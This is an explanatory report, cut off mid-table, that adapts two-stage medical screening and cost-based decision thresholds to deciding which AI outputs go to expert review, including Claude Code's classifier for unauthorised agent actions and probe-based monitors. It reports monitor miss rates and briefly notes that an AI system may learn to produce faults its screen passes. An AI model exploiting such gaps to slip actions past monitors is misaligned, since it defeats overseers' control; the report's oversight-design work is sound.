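# Which AI outputs deserve expert review? Cost-based thresholds from two-stage medical screening

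## What is two-stage screening, and how does reviewing AI outputs resemble it?

Two-stage screening is a way to look for a rare problem among many cases when examining every case thoroughly would cost too much. Every case gets a cheap test, called the screen, and the result determines which cases get a slower and more expensive examination, called the review. Health services look for cancer, tuberculosis and HIV this way. AI developers now use a similar method to decide which of a model's outputs a human expert or a stronger model should examine.

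For example, every two years the Dutch bowel cancer programme invites people aged 55 to 75 to take a stool test that detects traces of blood. People with an unfavourable result are referred for a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. According to RIVM's *Monitor Dutch colorectal cancer screening programme 2024* (2025), 1,503,556 people took the stool test in 2024, and 68,270 of them (4.5%) had an unfavourable result. Of these, 57,825 had a colonoscopy. Doctors found cancer in 2,298 of them (4.0%), and cancer or advanced polyps in 31.4%. Recorded complications followed 194 colonoscopies, and two people died. Without the stool test, the programme would have needed about 1.5 million colonoscopies to examine the same people.

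The AI case comes from Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and over time many stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a substitute for these requests, a classifier that checks the riskier actions before they run. The first stage is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons step by step in a second stage before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic has since made this check the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default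 in Claude Code*).

### The measures, with numbers

In this report, a fault is whatever a screen is meant to find. In the Dutch programme it is cancer, and in Claude Code it is an action that the user did not authorise. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that have a fault before any test. In 2021 the Dutch programme found cancer in 0.18% of participants, and doctors diagnosed it in roughly another 0.07% before their next invitation, so the base rate was about 0.25%, or one person in 400.

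Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it clears. RIVM reports a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 95.6% for the Dutch stool test in 2021. The test therefore missed 26.9% of cancers (its miss rate) and flagged 4.4% of people without cancer (its false-positive rate).

Both figures give the probability of a test result when we already know whether the case is faulty. A doctor holding an unfavourable result needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are faulty. To calculate it, we first need the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is in faulty cases than in sound ones. Here it is 73.1 divided by 4.4, or about 16.6. Multiplying the odds of a fault before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 399 become 16.6 to 399, which is a probability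 of 4.0%. This is close to the 4.5% of people examined by colonoscopy that year who were found to have cancer.

The positive predictive value can depend more on the base rate than on the quality of the test. *The Fast Track FIT study* gave a stool test to 5,040 English patients whose family doctors already suspected bowel cancer, and 3.0% of them had it. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, sensitivity was 85.4% and specificity 85.2%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was only 5.8, about a third of the Dutch figure. Yet the positive predictive value was 15.1%, because cancer was twelve times as common among these patients as in the Dutch study.

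Sensitivity and specificity can also shift when a test moves to a new setting. Both vary with how patients present and with the tests they have already had, according to *STARD 2015*, the reporting standard for studies of test accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015).

All of these measures require knowing which cases are faulty. The method used to decide this is called the reference standard, which Bossuyt and colleagues define as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. It is a "gold standard" only if it is error-free. The Dutch programme has to use two reference standards: colonoscopy for people with an unfavourable result, and later diagnoses for everyone else. For AI outputs, the standard is usually somebody's judgement. Anthropic's set of 52 real dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had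 flagged it afterwards. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used another AI model, GPT-4o, to label the test conversations, and a subset of the labels was checked by hand. A sensitivity of 95% against such labels means 95% agreement with the labeller on the cases labelled faulty, which may differ from the share of truly faulty cases caught.

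### Three ways to divide the work

Most screens produce a score, to which two cut-offs can be applied. A case passes if it scores below the lower cut-off and is blocked (in medicine, treated) if it scores above the upper one. A reviewer examines the cases in between. The usual designs differ in which of the two cut-offs they use.

A system that reviews every flagged case needs only the lower cut-off. The screen can clear a case but cannot make the final decision that it is positive. The Dutch programme, Claude Code and routine HIV testing all work this way. Statisticians call the rule "believe the negative", because a negative result from either test clears the case. Its advantage is that a false alarm at the first stage leads only to an unnecessary review. McKenzie and colleagues rely on this argument for their probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations.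 With the false-positive rate held to 1%, the probe caught just 43% of high-stakes conversations, too few for a monitor that works alone. It caught far more at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%, which are acceptable in a first filter if the second stage can handle the extra cases.

Reviewing only the uncertain middle uses both cut-offs. Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease are moving toward this approach. *Cut‐points and gray zones* describes a lower cut-off set for high sensitivity and an upper one set for high specificity, with a brain scan or spinal-fluid test for patients who fall between them. The FDA, the US medical regulator, evaluated one such blood test on 499 patients with cognitive impairment. The scan or fluid test confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones, and fewer than 20% of patients had results between the cut-offs.

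Google DeepMind has built the same thing for Gemini, its language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, let a probe decide at extreme scores whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, and sent the cases between the two cut-offs to a language model. With about 8% of cases deferred, the pair made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. (They screened users' requests, not the model's answers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

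Ahmed, Mcclish and Schubert (2011), in *Accuracy and cost comparison in medical testing using sequential testing strategies*, call this rule "believe the extreme". In their calculations it was never less accurate than "believe the negative" or its mirror image, "believe the positive", and it sent the fewest people to a second test. They assumed that the scores of the two tests follow a joint bell curve. Real scores may be least reliable at the extremes, where this rule accepts them without a second test. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, describe a trial of clinical rules for sore throats in children. Children at high risk of a bacterial infection were to get antibiotics, those at low risk no treatment, and only those in between a laboratory test. None of the rules identified high-risk or low-risk children accurately enough to replace the laboratory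 test.

How a designer finds the middle of the score range also matters. McKenzie and colleagues deferred the conversations whose scores lay closest to the median. That works on their test sets, which were built so that half the conversations were high-stakes. Where only 1% of outputs are faulty, the median output is ordinary, and a reviewer given the outputs around it would spend time on cases that nobody doubts.

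A designer can also use the screen solely to rule a fault out or solely to rule it in. D-dimer, a blood test for clots in the lung, is used to rule them out. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, put its specificity at about 50%, so about half the patients without a clot still go on to a CT scan. But even in a group where 22% of patients have a clot, more than 99% of negative results are correct, so patients who test negative can skip the scan. Korevaar and colleagues would accept a specificity as low as 30% from such a test if its sensitivity were 99.9%. Ruling out is formally the same as reviewing everything flagged, but differs in how low the designer sets the cut-off.

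Ruling in is the reverse design, in which a positive first result is final and negative cases go on to the second test. In tuberculosis screening, for example, a patient with suspected disease may get a genetic test if their sputum sample is negative under the microscope. This design finds the most faults, but it suits AI outputs badly when faults are rare, because nearly every output would test negative and need a review.

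### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are faulty. A screen with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks them all. Such accuracy is realistic for a cheap medical test. *Faecal immunochemical tests for patients with symptoms suggestive of colorectal cancer*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies, found pooled sensitivities of 87 to 90% and specificities of 78 to 88% for three stool tests at a low cut-off.

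The screen flags 90 of the 100 faulty outputs and passes the other 10. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 sound outputs, which makes 990 false alarms. The reviewer therefore receives 1,080 outputs, of which 90, or 8.3%, are faulty. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Dividing 90% by 10% gives a ratio of 9, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 99, a probability of one in twelve.

If the reviewer has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the screen's, the reviewer on average catches 85.5 of the 90 faulty outputs and wrongly blocks 19.8 of the 990 sound ones. More than four in five blocked outputs are then faulty.

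| Arrangement | Reviews | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 0 | 90 | 10 | 990 |
| Screen, then review of everything flagged | 1,080 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 19.8 |
| Review of every output, no screen | 10,000 | 95 | 5 | 198 |

Reviewing the 8,920 outputs that the screen passed would catch another 9.5 faults. That is about 940 reviews per fault, compared with fewer than 13 for the flagged outputs.

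The general rule behind the middle row is a multiplication. When a fault must trip both stages before anyone blocks it, and the stages err independently, the combined figures are

Se = Se₁ × Se₂

Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

where the subscripts mark the screen and the review. Here they give a sensitivity of 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% and a specificity of 1 − 0.10 × 0.02 = 99.8%. False-positive rates multiply just as sensitivities do, which is why the false alarms nearly vanish.

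*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) does the same calculation for COVID-19, using a rapid test (sensitivity 70%, specificity 97%) and a laboratory test (90% and 98%). Among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, the rapid test alone finds 14,000 of the infected and raises 2,400 false alarms. Retesting only the positives in the laboratory cuts the false alarms to 48, but also cuts the number of infected people found to 12,600. Retesting only the negatives instead increases the number found to 19,400 and the false alarms to 3,952.

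Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) note in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that researchers commonly assume tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how their tests depend on one another. Without independence, multiplying the two stages' rates no longer gives the exact combined rates. The combined sensitivity still cannot exceed that of either stage, because a reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot recover a fault that the screen passed, and may wrongly clear some that it caught. For example, in Claude Code, the fast filter missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and the full two-stage check missed 17%.

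A second stage can still be worthwhile for detection. The comparison holds the screen's cut-off fixed, but a developer can lower it when a reviewer checks the flags. Anthropic did so when it instructed its first stage to err toward blocking. A filter that flags 8.5% of harmless actions would be intolerable if every flag stopped the user's work, but when a second stage checks the flags first, the extra ones use some computation.

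### One vocabulary for two fields

Medicine and machine learning have separate names for most of these things.

| Term | In medicine | In AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Disease, target condition | Output that should not pass |
| Screen | Triage test, such as a stool test | Probe, fast classifier |
| Review | Confirmatory test, such as colonoscopy | Human expert, stronger model |
| Deferral | Referral | Escalation, routing |
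| Screen followed by review | Serial or sequential testing | Cascade |
| Base rate | Prevalence | Share of outputs that are faulty |
| Sensitivity | Sensitivity | Recall, true-positive rate |
| Positive predictive value | Positive predictive value | Precision |
| Reference standard | Biopsy, scan, later diagnosis | Ground-truth label |

Medical screening and AI output review are similar enough that every formula above applies to either column of the table. It is less clear whether the medical rules for choosing a cut-off also carry over. Those rules use costs and capacity as well as the quantities in the table, and they were developed for diseases that do not change in response to the test. An AI system, however, may learn to produce faults that its screen passes, and one defect can appear in thousands of outputs on the same day.

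## How likely must a fault be before a review is worth its cost?

After screening an output, a system can pass it, block it or send it for review. The choice with the lowest expected cost depends on how likely the output is to be faulty and on the costs of missing a fault (M), blocking a sound output (F) and doing one review (r). The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the medical version of this choice in papers published in 1975 and 1980. Their algebra applies to AI outputs once the quantities are renamed.

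### Choosing without a reviewer

The 1975 paper is about a doctor who has no further test to order and must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment gives a sick patient a net benefit B and a healthy patient a net harm H. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), the threshold given in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). If the benefit is nine times the harm, for example, the threshold is 10%.

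For AI outputs, blocking takes the place of treatment. If an output has a fault probability π, passing it costs πM on average and blocking it costs (1 − π)F. The two are equal when

π = F / (F + M)

This is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold with M in place of B and F in place of H. M is how much worse it is to pass a faulty output than to block it, and F is how much worse it is to block a sound output than to pass it. Because both are differences, any expense that passing and blocking share cancels out.

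If a missed fault costs $2,000 and blocking a sound output costs $100, the threshold is 100/2,100, or 4.8%. Without a reviewer, the system should therefore block an output with a 5% chance of being faulty, even though 19 out of 20 such outputs are sound.

### Adding a reviewer

Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of a diagnostic test, which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing when it is above the upper one. The test is worth doing only when the probability falls between the two, and the doctor then acts on the result.

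To find the two thresholds for AI outputs, we need the expected cost of a review. Let Se and Sp be the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The cost is

r + π(1 − Se)M + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)F

The first term is the reviewer's fee, the second is the cost of faults that the reviewer wrongly clears, and the third is the cost of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Setting this equal to πM, the cost of passing, gives the lower edge of the review band:

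[r + (1 − Sp)F] / [Se·M + (1 − Sp)F]

Setting it equal to (1 − π)F, the cost of blocking, gives the upper edge:

[Sp·F − r] / [Sp·F + (1 − Se)M]

In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) derive the same two expressions from the benefits and harms of treatment. They trace part of the calculation to Charles Peirce, who in 1884 worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

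The European Society of Cardiology used such a band in its 2013 guideline on stable coronary artery disease. It advised doctors not to test when the probability of disease was below 15%, to use non-invasive tests between 15% and 85%, and to diagnose without them above 85%. The society reasoned that these tests have a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%, so 15% of results are wrong. Böttcher and Felder point out that this reasoning ignores the cost of testing and treats a missed case as no worse than a needless treatment. Under those assumptions (r = 0 and M = F), the formulas give the same 15% to 85% band for a test that is 85% accurate. If a missed case were twice as bad as a needless treatment, the band would run from 8% to 74%.

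### Why an imperfect reviewer loses the top of the band

Suppose a review costs r = $20, with M and F still at $2,000 and $100. A perfect reviewer is then worth using when the probability of a fault is between 1% and 80%. The lower limit is r/M, because 100 reviews at $20 cost as much as one $2,000 loss, and the upper limit is 1 − r/F. If the reviewer catches 80% of faults and clears 95% of sound outputs, the range runs from 1.6% to only 15%.

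| Reviewer's sensitivity | Reviewer's specificity | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% to 80% |
| 100% | 95% | 1.2% to 79% |
| 99% | 95% | 1.3% to 65% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.3% to 38% |
| 80% | 95% | 1.6% to 15% |

Nearly all of the fall comes from missed faults. Suppose 100 outputs each have a 20% chance of being faulty. Blocking them all wastes about 80 sound outputs and costs $8,000. Sending them all to the reviewer with 80% sensitivity saves most of the sound outputs, but it costs $2,000 in fees and $400 for the sound outputs wrongly blocked. The reviewer also clears four of the 20 faulty outputs, which costs as much as blocking everything and brings the total to $10,400.

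De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe the upper threshold of a free test as the probability of disease at which a negative result lowers the patient's probability to the treatment threshold. Above it, even a negative result leaves disease likely enough to treat, so the test cannot change what the doctor does. In our case, without a reviewer, the system should block outputs with a fault probability above 4.8%. An output with a 30% fault probability still has an 8.3% chance of being faulty after our reviewer clears it, so the system should block it anyway. Even if reviews were free, the upper threshold would be only 19%.

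If an expert misses a fifth of the faults and each fault is expensive, it is better to block the most suspicious AI outputs without review, even though a natural instinct is to send those to the expert. The share of faults that human and model reviewers actually catch has to be measured.

### When no output is worth reviewing

As reviews become more expensive, the two edges move toward each other and meet at F / (F + M), the threshold without a reviewer. A review is most valuable at that point, because the choice between passing and blocking is a toss-up there. Böttcher and Felder give the value of a test at its peak, which in our symbols is

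(Se + Sp − 1) × FM / (F + M) − r

If this is negative, the band is empty and no output should go to the reviewer, whatever its score. In our example, a reviewer with 80% sensitivity is worth using only if the fee is below $71, and a perfect reviewer only if it is below $95.

FM / (F + M) is always smaller than both F and M. A review that costs more than F, the cost of blocking a sound output, is therefore never worthwhile, however expensive the faults are. Suppose a system can replace a blocked output with a new one, and the delay costs the user $5. F is then $5, and a $20 review is not worth its cost at any fault probability.

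In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) found cases of this in Burkina Faso. The World Health Organization's guideline was to test every patient with a fever and treat those who tested positive. The researchers calculated both thresholds for the rapid test, which cost €0.71, assuming treatment with the standard combination drug and a value of €3,150 per averted death. For children under five in the rainy season, the test would have been worth using only at a price below €0.44. Malaria caused 63% of their fevers, so the best choice was to treat them all without testing. In the dry season, testing these children was worthwhile only if the probability of malaria was between 1.0% and 2.8%. It was 3.2%, so treating without a test was again the best choice.

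Whether to test older children and adults for malaria depends on which costs are counted. Malaria caused 25% of their fevers in the rainy season. When Bisoffi and colleagues compared only deaths from the disease and from the drug, testing was the right choice for any probability of malaria between 3% and 61%, which included these patients. When they added the prices of the test and the drug, no probability justified testing, and 25% fell below the new treatment threshold of 52.5%. Nurses should then neither test these patients nor give them the combination drug, although a cheaper drug would be worth giving without a test. The inputs are rough. The assumed death rate from treatment, one in 10,000, is probably too high, and the calculation leaves out nonfatal illness.

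### The same rule in machine learning

Machine learning has a version of the review band for classifiers that can decline to decide a case, which is called rejecting it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model behind it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to reject a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least c, the cost of a rejection.

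With two classes and equally costly errors, this becomes a band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes it as accepting the positive label when its probability is above 1 − c, accepting the negative label when that probability is below c, and rejecting in between. The formulas above give the same band when M = F = 1, r = c and the reviewer is perfect. The lower edge r/M becomes c, and the upper edge 1 − r/F becomes 1 − c. The band vanishes when c is more than one half, because guessing then has a lower expected cost than review.

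Chow's cost c is the same for every rejected case. When a fallible reviewer takes over those cases, we must replace c with the full cost of a review, which varies with π because the reviewer makes different mistakes on faulty and sound outputs. Researchers still use Chow's rule as a reference point in "learning to defer", the modern name for training a model to hand cases to an expert. For example, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that one of its deferral rules is equivalent to Chow's.

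The rule also implies that a screen needs to be accurate mainly near the thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* gives the example of c = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. For the band from 1.6% to 15%, a screen has to distinguish a 1% chance of a fault from a 2% chance, but it may confuse 40% with 90%. Many screens estimate low probabilities poorly because their data contain few faults among the low scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, so a designer has to convert scores to probabilities carefully before using these formulas.

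### Setting error ceilings instead of prices

The methods so far require assigning a cost to a missed fault. Some designers prefer the Neyman–Pearson approach, which sets a maximum acceptable rate for one type of error and then minimizes the other. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives a reason from disease screening, where some consequences of a wrong result, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to cost precisely.

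Chan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Step Error-Controlling Classifiers With Application to Cost-Effective Disease Diagnosis*, extend this approach to two stages. Their classifiers use readily available information first and a costly biomarker only for selected people. They can rule an invasive procedure in or out, or leave a person in a "neutral zone" where the classification is indeterminate. The designer balances the cost of the biomarker tests against the classifier's accuracy and the number of people left in the neutral zone. Chan and colleagues apply the method to prostate cancer diagnosis.

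A ceiling on errors still implies a price for avoiding each fault. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope of the curve plotting errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold at each point. Avoiding one more error therefore takes five more rejections at a threshold of 20%, and a hundred at 1%. If a team's ceiling pushes its threshold down to 1%, the team pays for 100 reviews to avoid the last fault, which comes to $2,000 at $20 a review. If avoiding that fault is worth less than $2,000 to the team, the ceiling is too strict.

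A fixed ceiling on the miss rate can also become wasteful if faults become rarer. The screen in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and it sent the reviewer 12 outputs for every fault it flagged. If the base rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the screen still misses 10% of faults, so it still meets a 10% ceiling. But the reviewer now gets 112 outputs per flagged fault, and finding a fault that would have cost $2,000 takes $2,240 of reviews.

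A ceiling is also hard to verify. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* notes that even if an estimated classifier converges on the ideal one, it is not guaranteed to respect the ceiling in finite samples. The uncertainty is large when few faults are known. For instance, Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions are too few to distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 10% one with any confidence. Ceilings are still useful where a law or contract sets them, or where a fault is so serious that nobody will put a price on it. In those cases, a designer can choose the lowest-cost arrangement that meets the ceiling.

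### When is a screen worth having?

A first stage also costs money, and it can miss faults that the reviewer would have caught. Suppose first that it misses nothing the reviewer would find. If the screen costs s per case and flags a share q of cases, screening everyone and reviewing the flagged cases costs s + qr per case, and reviewing everyone costs r. The screen saves money when

s < (1 − q)r

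In other words, the screen must cost less than the reviews that it makes unnecessary.

Van't Hoog, Cobelens and colleagues (2013) examined this question for tuberculosis in *Optimal Triage Test Characteristics to Improve the Cost-Effectiveness of the Xpert MTB/RIF*. Xpert is a genetic test that cost $14 to $19 per person in the three countries they studied. They modelled 10,000 people with suspected tuberculosis first taking a hypothetical $5 triage test, with only those who tested positive going on to Xpert. With a triage test as sensitive as Xpert and a specificity of 75%, diagnostic costs fell by 42% in Uganda, 39% in South Africa and 34% in India.

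The simple formula reproduces these results closely. In Uganda, the triage test would correctly flag about 9% of people, who have tuberculosis that Xpert can detect, and falsely flag another 23%. The cost per person is then $5 plus 32% of $19.23, or about $11, which is 42% less than $19.23. A more specific test can cost more and save the same amount. Van't Hoog and colleagues found savings of about 40% for tests ranging from $6 with 85% specificity to $2 with 60% specificity.

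The result changes when the triage test misses cases. With a sensitivity of 95% relative to Xpert, triage cut diagnostic costs by 43% in Uganda, the poorest of the three countries, but the programme found 895 cases of tuberculosis instead of 912. Giving everyone Xpert would then cost $491 for each additional year of healthy life, almost exactly the World Health Organization's threshold of $487 for Uganda, so neither option was clearly better. In India and South Africa, the threshold was far higher than the cost of each additional year, so testing everyone with Xpert was the better choice. The model also left out patients who fail to return for the second test. Including them would make triage look worse.

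We can run the same check on the earlier example of 10,000 AI outputs, where the reviewer had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. With the costs used above, and leaving out the price of the screen, the totals are:

| Arrangement | Reviews | Missed faults | Sound outputs blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Review everything | $200,000 | $10,000 | $19,800 | $229,800 |
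| Screen alone, block what it flags | $0 | $20,000 | $99,000 | $119,000 |
| Screen, then review what it flags | $21,600 | $29,000 | $1,980 | $52,580 |

Without a screen, the best policy is to pass everything, because every output has the same 1% fault probability, just below this reviewer's band of 1.2% to 39%. The screen divides the outputs into a flagged group at 8.3%, inside the band, and a cleared group at 0.1%, well below it. This is worth $147,420, so the screen is worth up to $14.74 per output. A screen that left both groups below the band, both inside it, or both above it would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

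If two tests err independently and both must be positive, their order affects only their cost. Böttcher and Felder show that it is better to start with a test that is cheap and returns few positive results, because each positive result means paying for the second test. Their bowel cancer example also shows when to skip the second test. For a person with a 2% probability of cancer, confirming a positive stool test with a stool DNA test is worthwhile if the benefit of treating a cancer is at most about 20 times the harm of treating a healthy person. Above that ratio, the best policy in their calculation is to act on the $19 stool test alone. A positive stool test raises this person's probability of cancer to about 29%, which is above the upper edge of the range where the second test is worthwhile if missing a cancer does enough harm.

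### Where the costs come from

The fee for a review is usually the easiest of the three numbers to find. An organisation can time its reviewers and multiply by their wages, or read the price of a model call off its bill. If reviewers are scarce, the fee understates the true cost, because each review takes a reviewer away from another case. One way to get M is to ask an expert how many reviews would be worth doing to find one fault if the reviewer were perfect. The answer is M/r, the inverse of the lower edge. Böttcher and Felder report that a urologist, asked this about ultrasound for prostate cancer, said he would do no more than ten. Our example assumes the answer is 100.

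A designer can also ask for the threshold t itself and calculate M/F from it as (1 − t)/t. For example, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that someone who would treat at a 5% probability of disease is implying that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

People often state thresholds that are inconsistent with their own estimates of the harms. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of when clinicians would treat suspected tuberculosis. Most physicians said they would treat only above a probability of 20% to 50%. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and of its treatment were around 2% to 3%, even when based on the clinicians' own estimates of those harms. In Rwanda, including costs and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% clinicians gave by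 intuition. One explanation is that doctors consider a death they cause by treating worse than a death they allow by not treating. The people who set thresholds for AI review may well have a similar bias, though perhaps towards setting them too low if they hear more about missed faults than about blocked work.

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried a more structured method with postgraduate students, most of them doctors. Each group listed the harms of acting wrongly and of failing to act, discussed them, and then divided 100 points among them. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly. Four groups that considered treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis set thresholds between 50% and 53%. When some of the students decided on individual patient descriptions instead, their choices implied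 a threshold of 36%. Two groups that considered when to switch HIV drugs set thresholds of 24% and 42%, so the first group thought a missed switch was 3.1 times as bad as a needless one, and the second thought it was 1.4 times as bad. The method is quick and the participants accepted its results, but it does not produce a single threshold.

Part of the variation is legitimate because costs differ from case to case. In one South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, clinicians' decisions implied a threshold of 80% for stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, and 3.4% for unstable ones. Djulbegovic and colleagues found a similar spread among patients deciding whether to keep taking a blood thinner. Some would accept 22 additional bleeds to prevent one clot, while others thought the two equally bad, so the recurrence risk at which the drug was worth taking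 ranged from 0.3% to 5.9%. This is a reason to set M separately for each kind of AI output. A command that deletes a customer's database should have a much higher M than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

M must also match the definition of a fault. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of the disease and again in the harm it does. In their blood thinner example, this mistake produces an absurd threshold of 83% instead of the correct 5.9%. The same mistake is easy to make with AI-written code. Suppose attackers exploit one security flaw in fifty, at a cost of $100,000 each time. M is then $2,000 if a fault means any security flaw, or $100,000 if it means a flaw that attackers will exploit. A team that estimates the probability of exploitation but uses the $2,000 figure has counted the one-in-fifty chance twice, and will pass outputs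 that it should review.

### Costs from wages and lost customers

Companies can estimate the costs of reviews and errors from their own accounts. Bachar, Levi and colleagues did so for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026). Their system estimates the probability that a language model's verdict on a post or video is correct, and sends doubtful verdicts to a human. They calculated the cost of a review from moderators' time and hourly wage, and estimated the cost of an error from the revenue a business loses when undetected errors drive customers away. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. When blocking isn't an option, only the lower edge of the review range matters, so a review by a perfect moderator is worth its cost only when the model has more than about a 64% chance of being wrong.

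This makes the savings reported by Bachar and colleagues surprising. For GPT-4o mini on a set of text posts, they give an expected cost of $38 with their system and $127 if the company always trusts the model. Much of the difference comes from their cost formula, which counts the saving from each caught error twice. The formula removes the error from the missed errors and also subtracts its cost from the cost of the review. The test set had 150 errors, so the $127 works out at about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review. The system sent 148 verdicts to review, which alone would cost about $80.

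The published total implies that those reviews caught about 100 errors. If we count each error once, the system costs roughly $120, hardly less than trusting the model. It would still beat the simpler measures of uncertainty in the study, which sent more than twice as many verdicts to review. But there is little to gain from reviewing when a review costs nearly two-thirds as much as an error, and we can work that out from the threshold formula before anyone builds the system. Another weakness, which Bachar and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used one fixed cost for all errors, although real costs vary with severity.

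### What happens if M is wrong tenfold

Given this evidence, a designer's estimate of M could easily be ten times too high or too low. Multiplying all three costs by the same number changes nothing, since the formulas depend only on their ratios, but an error in M alone moves the whole band. For the reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and with F and r unchanged, the results are:

| Cost of a missed fault | Threshold without a reviewer | Review band |
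|---|---|---|
| $200 | 33% | 15% to 56% |
| $2,000 | 4.8% | 1.6% to 15% |
| $20,000 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.8% |

The three bands hardly overlap. An output with an 8% fault probability should pass if M is $200, go to the reviewer if M is $2,000, and be blocked if M is $20,000. With a perfect reviewer, the upper edge would stay at 80% for all three values of M, and the lower edge would fall from 10% to 0.1% as M rises.

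If M is really $2,000 in the earlier example of 10,000 screened outputs and the better reviewer, the right policy costs $52,580. A designer who believes that M is $200 would pass even the flagged outputs, which costs $200,000. One who believes that M is $20,000 would block every flagged output without a review, which costs $119,000. Overestimating M is less expensive here because it mainly blocks sound outputs at $100 each, while underestimating M lets through faults at $2,000 each. If blocking a sound output cost more, overestimating M could become the more expensive mistake.

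A team that cannot agree on M, the cost of a missed fault, can instead find the values of M that would justify a given action. Böttcher and Felder describe a medical method of this kind, decision-curve analysis, which fixes the probability of disease and finds the range of costs over which a test is worth using. For an output with an 8% fault probability and the reviewer who catches 80% of faults, review is the cheapest choice for any M between about $380 and $4,200. People who put M at $500 and at $4,000 can therefore agree to send that output to review. At a fault probability of 1%, the range is about $3,100 to $37,000, so only the person with the $4,000 estimate would choose review.

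## How do base rates and unreliable scores move the cut-off?

Neither formula for the edges of the review band includes the base rate. With the earlier costs of $20 for a review and $2,000 for a missed fault, a perfect reviewer should see any output with a fault probability above 1%, whether one output in ten is faulty or one in a thousand. But most screens produce a score, and the fault probability for a given score depends on the base rate. As faults become rarer, the probability threshold stays at 1%, but the score cut-off has to rise.

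### From a probability to a score

Let t be the threshold probability, p the base rate and LR the likelihood ratio of a score. Since the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of a fault, a case should go to review when

LR × p/(1 − p) > t/(1 − t)

Dividing both sides by the odds before the test gives the rule for the score:

LR > [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p]

With t = 1%, the required ratio is about 0.09 at a base rate of 10%, 1 at a base rate of 1%, and 10 at a base rate of 0.1%. So at a base rate of 10%, an output should go to review unless its score is at least 11 times as common among sound outputs as among faulty ones, while at 0.1% it should go to review only if its score is at least 10 times as common among faulty outputs as among sound ones.

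To see what this does to a screen, suppose that the scores of sound and faulty outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that a cut-off halfway between them gives the 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity of the earlier example. The best cut-offs for t = 1% then have these results:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reviews per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
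| 10% | 0.09 | 98.7% | 63.5% | 4,269 |
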